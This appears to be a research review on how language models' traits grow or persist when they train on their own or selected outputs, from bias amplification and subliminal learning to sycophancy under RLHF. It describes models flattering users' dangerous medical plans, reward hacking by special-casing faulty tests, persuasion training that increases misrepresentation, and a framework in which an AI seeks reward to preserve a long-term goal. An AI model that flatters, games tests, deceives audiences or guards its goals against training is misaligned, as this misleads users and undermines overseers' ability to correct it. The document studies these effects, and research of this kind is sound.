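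Average accuracy can rise even if training doesn't consistently push the model toward correct answers. Suppose accuracy is σ(z), and random training raises z by 2 in half the runs and lowers it by 2 in the others. A model that starts at 13.5% ends at 53.6% or 2.1%, for an average of 27.8%, although the average z hasn't changed. The average accuracy rises because a low score has much more room to rise than to fall. This could explain some of the average gain, but not all of it, because it would also predict gains for the Llama models that got worse.

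The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompts. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, one of 32 runs raised a model's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the prompts contained only random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction may have led the model to write in its maths format, giving the random updates something useful to reinforce. Random rewards seem to be harmful when the prompts cover many subjects. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), training this way made the model's outputs more random and severely damaged its abilities.

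Noise is also much less dependable than true rewards. In Mao and colleagues' main experiment, true rewards raised the score of the OLMo-2 version from the end of pretraining by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. Across twelve versions from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

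### How much information is enough

An informative signal doesn't have to be accurate. Gupta and Joshi measure the information in a faulty checker with

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers it accepts) − (share of correct answers it rejects)

If a model answers correctly with probability p, the covariance between reward and correctness is J × p(1 − p). A perfect checker has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. Reversing a random 40% of a perfect checker's verdicts lowers J to 0.2.

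In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, this was nearly enough. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. It didn't learn when half were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

Errors that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones, because a model can learn to exploit a consistent mistake, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out. Egashira and colleagues trained a model using a checker for arithmetic problems that also accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python". The model's pass@1 was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker worked correctly. In another study, judges that were right 81% of the time or less left a model worse than it started, while judges that were right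 at least 92% of the time improved it.

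## Do behavioural traits grow when a model copies itself?

Selection for correct answers can make a model more capable, but the usual worry about dispositions is that a mild tendency might compound by itself as each model learns from the one before. In *Supervising AIs Improving AIs*, which summarises work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, Quintin Pope suggests that repeated self-training could amplify any mildly held preference or belief, including political attitudes and habits of style.

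Pope's main example is a model that cleans up its own training data. Suppose the model is slightly biased against a group of people and deletes texts it considers factually implausible. It will delete too many favourable texts about the group, so the next model will have a stronger bias. If half the texts about the group are hostile, and the model deletes 10% of the favourable ones and 5% of the hostile ones, the hostile share rises to 51.4%. After ten rounds at the same rates it reaches 63%, and it would rise faster if each model deleted more favourable texts than the last.

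The deletions depend on content, so this is selection. Pope's other examples also add something to plain imitation, such as a request to improve the text or a reward for a particular style, so we can't learn from them whether a preference grows when a model copies everything its predecessor wrote.

### Political bias in GPT-2

An experiment on political bias seemed to confirm the worry. In *Bias Amplification* (2024, presented at a conference in 2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote its own version of each article by continuing the headline and successive blocks of the real text, and the next model was trained on the results.

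A separate classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles right-leaning before any fine-tuning. The share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced set of real articles and peaked at 67.6% after six rounds of training on generated ones. The share of centrist articles stayed near 35%, so the additional right-leaning articles mainly replaced left-leaning ones.

However, Wang and colleagues generated the text deterministically, so a given prompt always led to the same continuation. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, show why this matters using indistinguishable pictures of healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors. A model that always chooses the most likely label calls everyone in new pictures a nurse, so adding its labels to the training data raises the share of nurses, whereas a model that samples its labels keeps the ratio at two to one. In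 their experiments with language models, toxicity and repetition were much more stable under sampling than under beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations.

Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on how far a bias can grow when new human data keep arriving. If training never changes the bias by more than δ relative to the data, and each round adds m human examples and k generated ones, the total change stays below

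δ × (m + k) / m

If δ is one percentage point and there are four generated examples for every human one, the bias can never move by more than five percentage points. The main GPT-2 chain included no new human articles after the first round, so the theorem doesn't limit how far its bias can move.

A simulation by Wang and colleagues also suggests that how the outputs were generated mattered. They repeatedly fitted a curve to samples from the previous fit, weighting each sample by the current model's probability for it. This has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.5. The curve became steadily more peaked with the weights but did not change without them.

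Real articles kept a political leaning from growing only when they were balanced. When each round included 10% of the original articles, the right-leaning share was 41.9% after ten rounds, lower than in the untrained GPT-2. In a second experiment, where all the real articles were centrist, keeping 10% of them preserved the quality of the text, but the centrist share still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%.

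Later measurements in the main chain are also hard to interpret because the text became incoherent. By the tenth round, the model's version of one immigration article consisted mostly of the words "the president", and the classifier gave it a 58% probability of being right-leaning. The GPT-2 result is therefore good evidence that a bias can grow when models learn from their most likely outputs, but it doesn't test plain imitation.

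### Seven implanted traits

Roe and colleagues studied larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, and a wider range of traits:

- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone
- misalignment, in the form of reckless financial advice
- hopelessness
- lucky, a superstitious optimism
- sycophancy
- NVIDIA bear, a pessimism about the chip maker's shares
- misanthropy

To implant a trait, the experimenters fine-tuned an ordinary model on a few examples written by another model. The seeded model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and its answers became the training data for the next round. For each trait and model, they searched for the numbers of seed examples that would produce a weak, moderate or strong version of the trait.

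GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 test questions per trait from 1 to 100, once for the strength of the trait and once for coherence. The experimenters averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4o-mini assigned to each, instead of using only its first choice. For example, if it assigned 40% to a score of 75, 30% to 80 and 20% to 70, the answer received 75.6.

A run counted as amplification if the trait score in any round from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points above the seeded model's score. This margin excludes most of the judge's noise, but a run can qualify on a single high round, and no run can qualify if the seeded model scored above 85.

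With SFT, most traits persisted or faded. Bliss stayed roughly constant when each round used 250 or 1,000 answers, and in a longer test it lasted for 20 rounds without growing. Traits grew only in isolated settings with small batches. The lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round.

The two extra examples may not have caused that reversal. Roe and colleagues repeated runs that had shown growth, changing only the random seeds, and the lucky trait didn't grow again in any of 20 attempts. The table shows how many repeats met the 15-point threshold, first with the original seeded model and then with a newly seeded one.

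| Trait | Same seeded model | New seeded model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, weights carried over | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA bear | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The last column is less informative than it looks, because many of its chains had no trait to amplify. Going from 14 to 16 seed examples could take hopelessness from barely present to moderate, so repeating the seeding often failed to implant the trait at all.

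Chance could account for some of the isolated growth. If the score were the share of answers with the trait, drift over four rounds of 40 answers would typically move a trait found in half the answers by 15.5 points, enough to cross the threshold in either direction. With 1,000 answers per round, drift would typically move it by 3.2 points, which fits the observation that larger batches kept traits steady.

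Hopelessness is harder to explain by drift, because drift has no preferred direction, yet hopelessness rose by at least 15 points in two thirds of the repeats from the same seeded models. Something about those models favoured growth. The training applied no filter, so this points to a transmission bias. In some runs the score climbed to between 83 and 99 while the answers turned into loops of apology or repeated words. Once a model starts to repeat itself, the repetition may be very easy for the next model to learn.

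### Growth and coherence

Roe and colleagues also tested documents, which resemble the web pages that future models will learn from. The models completed neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and each round of training used the completions. Only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA bear and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, the trait grew with 30 documents per round and held steady or declined with 50. Some of these cases recurred when the experimenters changed the batch size or learning rate, so the growth was not always due to chance.

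Traits that grew usually damaged the model's writing. The lucky model ended up answering mostly in emojis, and the misaligned document model produced short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues consider this a natural safeguard, since developers would notice a model that no longer wrote sensibly.

Sycophancy is a worrying exception. In the runs where it grew, the answers became formulaic praise but still read fluently. When a user described a plan to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils, the models praised the user's courage and raised no objection. A developer who checked only whether the text was readable could miss the change.

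### Preferring the newest model

Traits grew reliably only when models were trained using DPO with weights carried over and the latest model's answers preferred to the original's. The lucky and bliss traits rose strongly, sometimes approaching the maximum score. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose at all.

The models also stayed more coherent than in the SFT runs, although their sentences became much shorter. In the successful lucky runs, the number of plausible next words increased along with the trait, so the model wasn't just repeating one stock answer. The number fell sharply when coherence broke down.

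The preference pairs rewarded the trait by construction, because any extra superstition in the latest model made the preferred answers more superstitious than the rejected ones. The difference doesn't have to be visible at first. Early models in these chains scored almost the same as the original, but the trait later grew rapidly.

Traits mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the original model, even though the experimenters chose the pairs by the same rule. A simplified calculation suggests why. Take the log-odds of flattery, log(p / (1 − p)), and let a be the gap between the latest model and the original. The pairs contain flattery only because of this gap, so suppose that a round of DPO pushes the model by c × a. Then:

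- continuing: new gap = a + c × a
- restarting: new gap = c × a

Suppose the original model flatters in 10% of answers, the seeded one in 12%, and c is 0.3.

| Round | Continuing | Restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 5 | 19.2% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 65.2% | 10.0% |

When weights carry over from one round to the next, any positive c makes the trait grow, because each round's change adds to the earlier ones. When training restarts each round, a single round has to recreate the whole gap, so the trait grows only if c is above 1.

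On this account, growth required both selection and weights that accumulated its effects. But restarting also weakened the selection, since a model that has returned to its original behaviour produces preferred answers much like the rejected ones. Users with a fixed taste for flattery would keep selecting for it just as strongly after each restart, so restarts might only keep the model's flattery moderately above 10%.

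Restarting may also give less protection when training lasts longer. If the models differ only in how often they flatter, a perfect fit to an unlimited number of pairs gives c = 1/β. Roe and colleagues used β from 0.025 to 0.4, which would make c between 2.5 and 40. Their rounds contained only 40 to 160 pairs, each used once, so training stopped far short of a perfect fit. In one test with restarts, a constant learning rate and 600 pairs per round raised the lucky score slightly, but the score stopped rising after the second round. Higher learning rates mostly made the models incoherent.

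### The missing control

Isolating the effect of the preferences requires chains that carry weights over without favouring the trait. Roe and colleagues ran two such tests with plain imitation. In the SFT test, hopelessness grew in 16 of 30 repeats when weights carried over and in 20 of 30 when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The other test used the same 4-billion-parameter model as the DPO runs and continued training it on its own documents. It showed no significant growth.

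These results suggest that carrying weights over doesn't by itself amplify a trait, as the zero-gradient result predicts. But neither test isolates the effect of the preference signal, because SFT and DPO also differ in their loss, learning rate and training data.

A closer control would keep the DPO procedure and the accumulated weights but draw both answers in each pair from the latest model and choose the preferred one at random. The preferred and rejected answers would then be equally flattering on average. If lucky and bliss still grew, the cause would be something in repeated DPO updates, not a preference for newer answers. If they didn't grow, selection and accumulation would both be necessary.

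Roe and colleagues didn't report such a run. They did try drawing the rejected answers from the model two rounds back instead of the original model, and the trait again grew reliably. But that variant still rewards any increase in the trait from one round to the next.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

The traits in those chains were visible in the training text. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can also pass through text that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed everything except correctly formatted numbers. Another copy of the same model, trained on these lists, became more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

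This is possible because a network uses the same parameters for many tasks. In a simple example, a model has two parameters, a and b, both starting at zero. Its preference for owls equals a, and the numbers it writes depend on a + b. Teaching it to like owls raises a to 1, which also changes its numbers. A copy of the original model, with both parameters still at zero, then learns to match these numbers. Gradient descent raises a and b equally until both are 0.5. The copy now has half the first model's preference for owls, although it saw no text about them.

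Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. If a student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot make the student worse on the measure the teacher was trained to improve. The effect can be zero, and the theorem depends on the shared starting weights. In the example, a different network whose numbers depended only on b would learn nothing about owls.

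Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how complex the change can be. Before training, the Qwen model in the study mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers about animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. For the animals tested, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

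The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Nief and colleagues trained with Qwen's usual prompt, which introduces the model by name. With an empty prompt at test time, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. Switching on the trained addition only while the model processed the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for other animals, so the new preference was tied to that word.

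Later work found hidden transfer in more settings. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight new fine-tuning tasks and calls it a general phenomenon. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how 30 traits affect one another in four open models and found similar clusters of related traits in each. One of the four models was a version of Llama 3.1, a model in which Nief and colleagues had seen no effect. Testing more tasks and traits doesn't answer the objection about LoRA, though, because that objection concerns how the student is trained.

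### An owl preference over ten rounds

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated this step across a series of models. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 90 answers about owls, then had it continue 30,000 number sequences. They removed every reply that contained anything but digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Each copy then wrote the numbers for the next, for ten rounds in three separate lineages.

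Vo and colleagues asked each model 20 questions that invited it to choose an animal, and collected three answers to each. Owl training had moved the internal activations of the first models in the other two lineages in a particular direction, and Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's activations had moved in that direction.

| Model | Answers mentioning owls | Internal shift, relative to first model |
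|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| First model, trained on owl text | 100% | 100% |
| After 1 round of numbers | 55.6% | 71–80% |
| After 10 rounds of numbers | 21.1% | 56–58% |

The preference never grew, but it was still there after ten rounds in all three lineages. A two-round control chain without the initial owl training showed essentially no shift.

Drift doesn't fit this pattern well. Each lineage began with about 20,000 to 29,000 number sequences per round, so sampling luck should have had little effect. It would also have scattered the lineages, but they finished fairly close together, at 18%, 20% and 25%. The format filter can't explain why the preference survived either, because it selected against open expression of the preference by removing any reply that mentioned owls.

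The results fit better with a return to the original model's behaviour. From the first round of numbers to the tenth, the owl rate fell by an average of about 10% per round, close to the rate in the earlier example, where training closed nine tenths of the gap. A smaller batch also produced a weaker copy, as this explanation predicts. After training on only 444 of one lineage's number sequences, the next model mentioned owls in 3.9% of its answers to an older set of questions, compared with 36.7% after training on the full set. The smaller set also meant fewer training steps, so it isn't clear whether the shortage of data or the shorter training mattered more.

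But the decline slowed, from about 14% per round in the first half of the chain to 7% in the second, whereas a constant pull towards the original model would remove the same fraction every round. The two-parameter example suggests one possible reason for the slowing. Its first copy loses half the preference, but a second copy that fits the first one's numbers exactly also ends with both parameters at 0.5 and loses nothing more. In a real network, the part of a preference that affects the numbers may survive for many rounds after the rest has gone, in which case the preference would appear to stop declining in a long enough chain.

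Ten rounds are too few to show whether the owl rate would eventually reach zero. A curve that levels off at 23% fits the behaviour slightly better than one that declines to zero, while the internal shift follows a power law with no sign of levelling off. Vo and colleagues also chose two of the three lineages because the first models in those lineages produced unusually many valid number sequences. The large fall in the first round is a separate matter, because only in that round did the training data change from owl text to numbers.

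A behavioural test can also miss a trait that is still present. When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-round models did not mention owls in any of 180 answers, but their activations were still shifted on every question. They then measured how each of these models' activations differed from the original model's, and added that difference to the original model's activations as it wrote. The original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, also without the system prompt.

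## Can selection change traits it does not target?

Training a model on its clearest answers can also make it more flattering if those answers tend to be more flattering. Livestock breeders know this kind of side effect, and geneticists have two explanations for it.

### Side effects of selective breeding

Breeders who selected dairy cows for higher milk yield also made them less fertile. Geneticists call such a change a correlated response. It occurs when some of the same genes affect both traits, and its size is

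change in fertility = change in yield × (genetic covariance of yield and fertility / genetic variance of yield)

A gene variant can also spread without affecting the selected trait. In 1974 John Maynard Smith and John Haigh described how, when a useful variant spreads, nearby variants on the chromosome spread along with it, because offspring usually inherit them together. They called this hitchhiking.

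Hitchhiking and correlated responses both have counterparts in language models. Flattery hitchhikes when it occurs in the same answers as the quality the filter selects for, and this effect is part of the Price equation's selection term. A correlated response occurs when the same parameters influence two traits, so training on one changes the other even if the second trait does not appear in the training answers. Subliminal learning is an example, and it is part of the transmission term.

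Suppose that 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, and that 80% of these are clear, compared with 50% of the rest. A filter passes 60% of clear answers and 30% of unclear ones, whether or not they flatter. It passes 54% of flattering answers and 45% of the others, so the share of flattery rises to 11.8%. If the model copies the filtered answers exactly, the share reaches 13.1% after a second round. It can never exceed 15.1%, the share of flattery among the clear answers at the start, because once every answer is clear, the filter passes flattering answers and others at the same rate. A hitchhiking gene variant stops spreading for the same reason once the whole population carries the useful variant.

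### A theorem about sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimising a reward makes a model more sycophantic. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user states or implies. Mistakes the model would make without any hint from the user don't count.

Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, let r be the answer's reward, and let t be the strength of optimisation, which is the inverse of the penalty β. As in the theory of Ferbach and colleagues, where t counted rounds, the optimum gives each answer a weight of e^(t·r). The new average of g is therefore the average of g × e^(t·r) divided by the average of e^(t·r). Subtracting the original average of g gives the theorem:

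change in average g = Cov(g, e^(t·r)) / average of e^(t·r)

All the averages are over the original model's answers to one prompt. The right-hand side is the selection term of the Price equation, with e^(t·r) as the fitness. There is no transmission term because the theorem assumes that training reaches the optimum exactly.

For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average weight between answers with and without it, where p is the original rate. If answers that agree with the user have 1.5 times the weight of corrections, agreement rises by 10 percentage points when the model originally agreed half the time, 4.3 points when it agreed 10% of the time, and 0.5 points when it agreed 1% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect almost disappears in a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. But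 this protection weakens over repeated rounds of selection. If the ratio stays at 1.5, a rate of 1% becomes 37% after ten rounds.

When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately t × Cov(g, r), and only the average rewards matter. Strong optimisation gives more influence to rare answers with very high rewards, which can reverse the result. Suppose agreeing answers always get a reward of 1, while corrections get 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Corrections average 0.5, so weak optimisation increases agreement. But at t = 1, the average weight is 15.7 for corrections and 2.7 for agreement, so agreement falls.

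A similar formula applies to best-of-N sampling, where the software draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward:

change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here U is the share of the model's answers whose reward is no higher than that of the answer being weighted. With N = 4, the best answer has a weight of 4 and the median answer has a weight of 0.5. With N = 16, the weights are 16 and 0.0005. Unlike the first formula, this one requires no assumption about training, because the model's parameters don't change.

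The reward often comes from a model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. If that model fits the choices exactly, it gives agreeing answers a higher average reward than corrections when the average log-odds of people preferring the agreeing answer are positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat corrections 70% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing answers win 63% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are −0.16, so the learned reward favours corrections on average.

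Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to correct the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score than the correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

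They then let an ordinary fine-tuned model answer freely and applied best-of-N selection. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This confirms the predicted direction, although selecting among finished answers can't test what happens when a model learns from them. A version trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned model, even though the reward favoured corrections on most prompts. These two findings are compatible because the 30–40% figure is a share of prompts and doesn't reflect the size of each gap.

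### Where the covariance comes from

Reward models can favour traits that people don't. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to increase length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. On average across the five features, the amount of a feature correlated −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Part of the cause was the reward models' training data. For example, when only one of two answers in the data contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

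For flattery, the reward models' preferences were similar to people's. General-purpose models acting as judges favored flattery much more, choosing the more flattering version in about 75–85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. The exact figures are uncertain because people rated only 100 pairs per feature. Still, developers who replace human raters with such a model could select for flattery when the human raters would not have.

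One remedy is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops optimisation from increasing agreement. In the example with a weight ratio of 1.5, this penalty is log(1.5) / t. They have not tested the penalty in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

Correcting one trait can also change others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and penalised long answers. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, the same training did not change confidence or trivia accuracy.

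Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Hitchhiking is a simpler description, because expressions of doubt take up words and short answers tend to leave them out. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers can't tell from scores on a fixed set of test answers whether a correction has succeeded or has shifted the bias elsewhere, even if they know the true reward of every answer, so they have to examine what the newly trained model writes. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift.

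### Training on messages that win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether selecting for persuasion also selects for deception. The three tasks were writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items.

For every training item, Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote two messages, each preceded by reasoning. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different biographies, who commented on the messages and chose between them. Rejection fine-tuning then trained the model on the message most of them preferred, together with its reasoning. A second method, text feedback, did the same and also trained the model to predict each audience member's comments.

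The first table shows how far each trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sales | Llama | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Elections | Qwen | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Elections | Llama | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Social media | Qwen | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Social media | Llama | 2.8 | 2.4 |

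The audience's preferences carried over to people in the one case El and Zou checked. Human raters preferred the sales pitches of the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons.

GPT-4o then checked every test message against its source for harmful content. The next table gives the percentage of messages with each problem.

| Problem | Model | Before | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
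|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| | Llama | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour (social media) | Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
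| | Llama | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, although the models were prompted to be truthful. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention what the case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the model advertised "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it advertised silicone, which the product description did not mention.

Text feedback produced slightly larger gains on average than rejection fine-tuning in all three tasks. Its average relative increase in harm was also larger, at about 34% compared with 29%, but the difference varied by model and task. Text feedback also trains the model on comments written by GPT-4o-mini, so the methods differ in more than the amount of selection.

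The absolute changes were small, at most 3.3 percentage points. The 57% relative increase in misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches amounts to about five more pitches in 1,024. Its win rate barely changed, so it is hard to attribute the increase to selection for winning. The comparisons are with untrained models. A comparison with a copy trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the harm came from fine-tuning itself.

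A second audience, defined by demographic details such as age and income instead of biographies, changed which harms increased. Populism and misrepresentation again rose, by an average of 19% and 18% in relative terms. Election disinformation was unchanged on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%. This is expected under the selection view, because a different audience's choices covary with different features of the messages. The fall in disinformation in Llama's social media posts is also consistent with this view, since a negative covariance makes a trait rarer.

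### Cheating without examples of cheating

In those experiments, a filter could favour harmful messages because there were some to choose from. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found that cheating increased after they removed every example of it from the training data. This result is harder to explain by selection.

They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a few tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, but a model can cheat by adding a special rule for that one input. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The experiment had three steps:

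1. GPT-4o-mini answered under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if this required special rules. It cheated in 28% of answers.
2. The experimenters drew ten answers per problem, picked honest ones, and removed any remaining cheating with the help of another model. They also checked answers by hand and removed two or three cases that the model had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt.

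The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the experimenters trained on honest answers but kept the system prompt, cheating fell.

Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase to the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. The filter checked only the program, but training reinforced the reasoning as well. In half of the examples that passed the filter, the model mentioned the tests in its reasoning. In 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one was wrong. One task was to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers. The model considered adding a condition to get around the incorrect test, then wrote the correct function.

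A rough calculation shows how this could increase cheating. If every cheating answer also stated an intention to pass the tests, then about 51% of answers under the system prompt stated that intention, and 55% of those cheated. Suppose that without the prompt, the original model states the intention in 10% of answers and still cheats in 55% of those. It then cheats in 5.5% of all answers. A copy that states the intention in 32% of answers would cheat more than the original unless training reduced the 55% rate to below 17%.

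By the same reasoning, training should reduce cheating in a model that already states the intention more often than the training examples do. This is consistent with what Azarbal and colleagues found when they trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training. Every model cheated more after training without the system prompt than after training with it.

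The filter is an unlikely cause, since it removed all the cheating and the version with the prompt left in also used a filter. One reader suggested that it might have contributed if it mostly removed problems where cheating was easy, because the remaining problems might be ones where a model could talk about cheating but not do it. Drawing ten answers per problem reduces this effect, because most problems then have at least one honest answer to keep.

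The increase occurred only when the prompt was changed. If the prompt is left in during training, the examples contain no more reasoning about tests than the model would already produce, so the model mainly learns to be honest. Without the prompt, they contain far more of this reasoning than the model would normally write. The procedure is context distillation with a filter added, and the filter removed the cheating but left other effects of the prompt in place.

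The changed prompt most likely led to cheating because the models imitated the surviving reasoning. Hidden signals like those in subliminal learning may also have contributed. That would explain why the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, but such signals usually don't pass between different models. The best test would be to train on the programs with the reasoning removed. Azarbal and colleagues agreed with readers that this would be valuable, but they had not done it. Separate experiments by Anthropic support the idea that training on text can change how often a model cheats, even when cheating isn't rewarded. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents changed a model's rate of reward hacking, mostly within the first 59 million tokens.

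If selection means weighting answers by whether they cheat, this experiment is a counterexample to the selection view. The view can still account for the result if the reasoning is treated as a separate trait, which the changed prompt made more common and the filter only partly removed. But this explanation also relies on the transmission term, because it assumes that learning a habit of reasoning leads the model to the behaviour that usually follows it.

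The evidence comes from 146 examples and one kind of programming task, although a multiple-choice version gave a similar result. Azarbal and colleagues don't think this mechanism explains why today's leading models cheat.

### Several motives for the same behaviour

Alex Turner argued that the result supports a view he had held since 2022, that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Another reader said that training on written reasoning certainly makes that reasoning more likely, but that the gradient favours whatever internal change most easily makes the same words more likely, and this change need not strengthen the computation that originally produced them.

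The behavioral selection model is a framework for predicting the motives of advanced AI systems. It describes a network as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are internal computations that influence what the system does. A pattern gains influence if it causes behaviour that training rewards. Some patterns act as motives by favouring actions that the system expects to bring about a particular result. When several patterns lead to equally well-rewarded behaviour, which of them gains influence depends on factors other than selection, known in the framework as implicit priors.

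For a coding system that earns rewards for passing tests and pleasing a reward model, three kinds of motive could all earn the maximum:

- a desire for reward itself, or for something closely tied to being selected
- a long-term goal that the system can pursue only if training leaves it in place, so that it seeks high reward as a means to that goal
- a collection of narrow habits, such as passing tests in one setting and sounding polite in another

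The developers' intended motive, such as following instructions, earns less reward whenever the grading is flawed. Suppose it starts with 94% of the influence, reward-seeking with 4%, and a long-term goal with 2%. If the last two each earn 5% more than the intended motive in every round, then after 100 rounds the shares are 11%, 60% and 30%. Selection has greatly reduced the intended motive, but the ratio between the other two is still two to one.

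Researchers disagree about which motives the priors favour. They might favour long-term goals, because there are many possible long-term goals and few ways to want reward. But wanting reward directly is quicker, because the system can skip reasoning about why reward serves a further goal, and narrow habits are quicker still. Pretraining may favour the intended motive if human writing makes it familiar.

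*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a related limit for reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. If the checker is the only source of information about correctness, even a full record of training, including every answer, verdict and gradient, isn't enough to distinguish correct answers from those that exploit the checker's mistakes.

Some experiments find motives that go beyond the rewarded behaviour. OpenAI examined versions of its o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, using synthetic documents to tell each version which coding styles the grader preferred. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, while their deference to other authorities stayed close to zero. Under the framework, this is the expected result if reward-seeking was gaining influence, though it comes from a single run.

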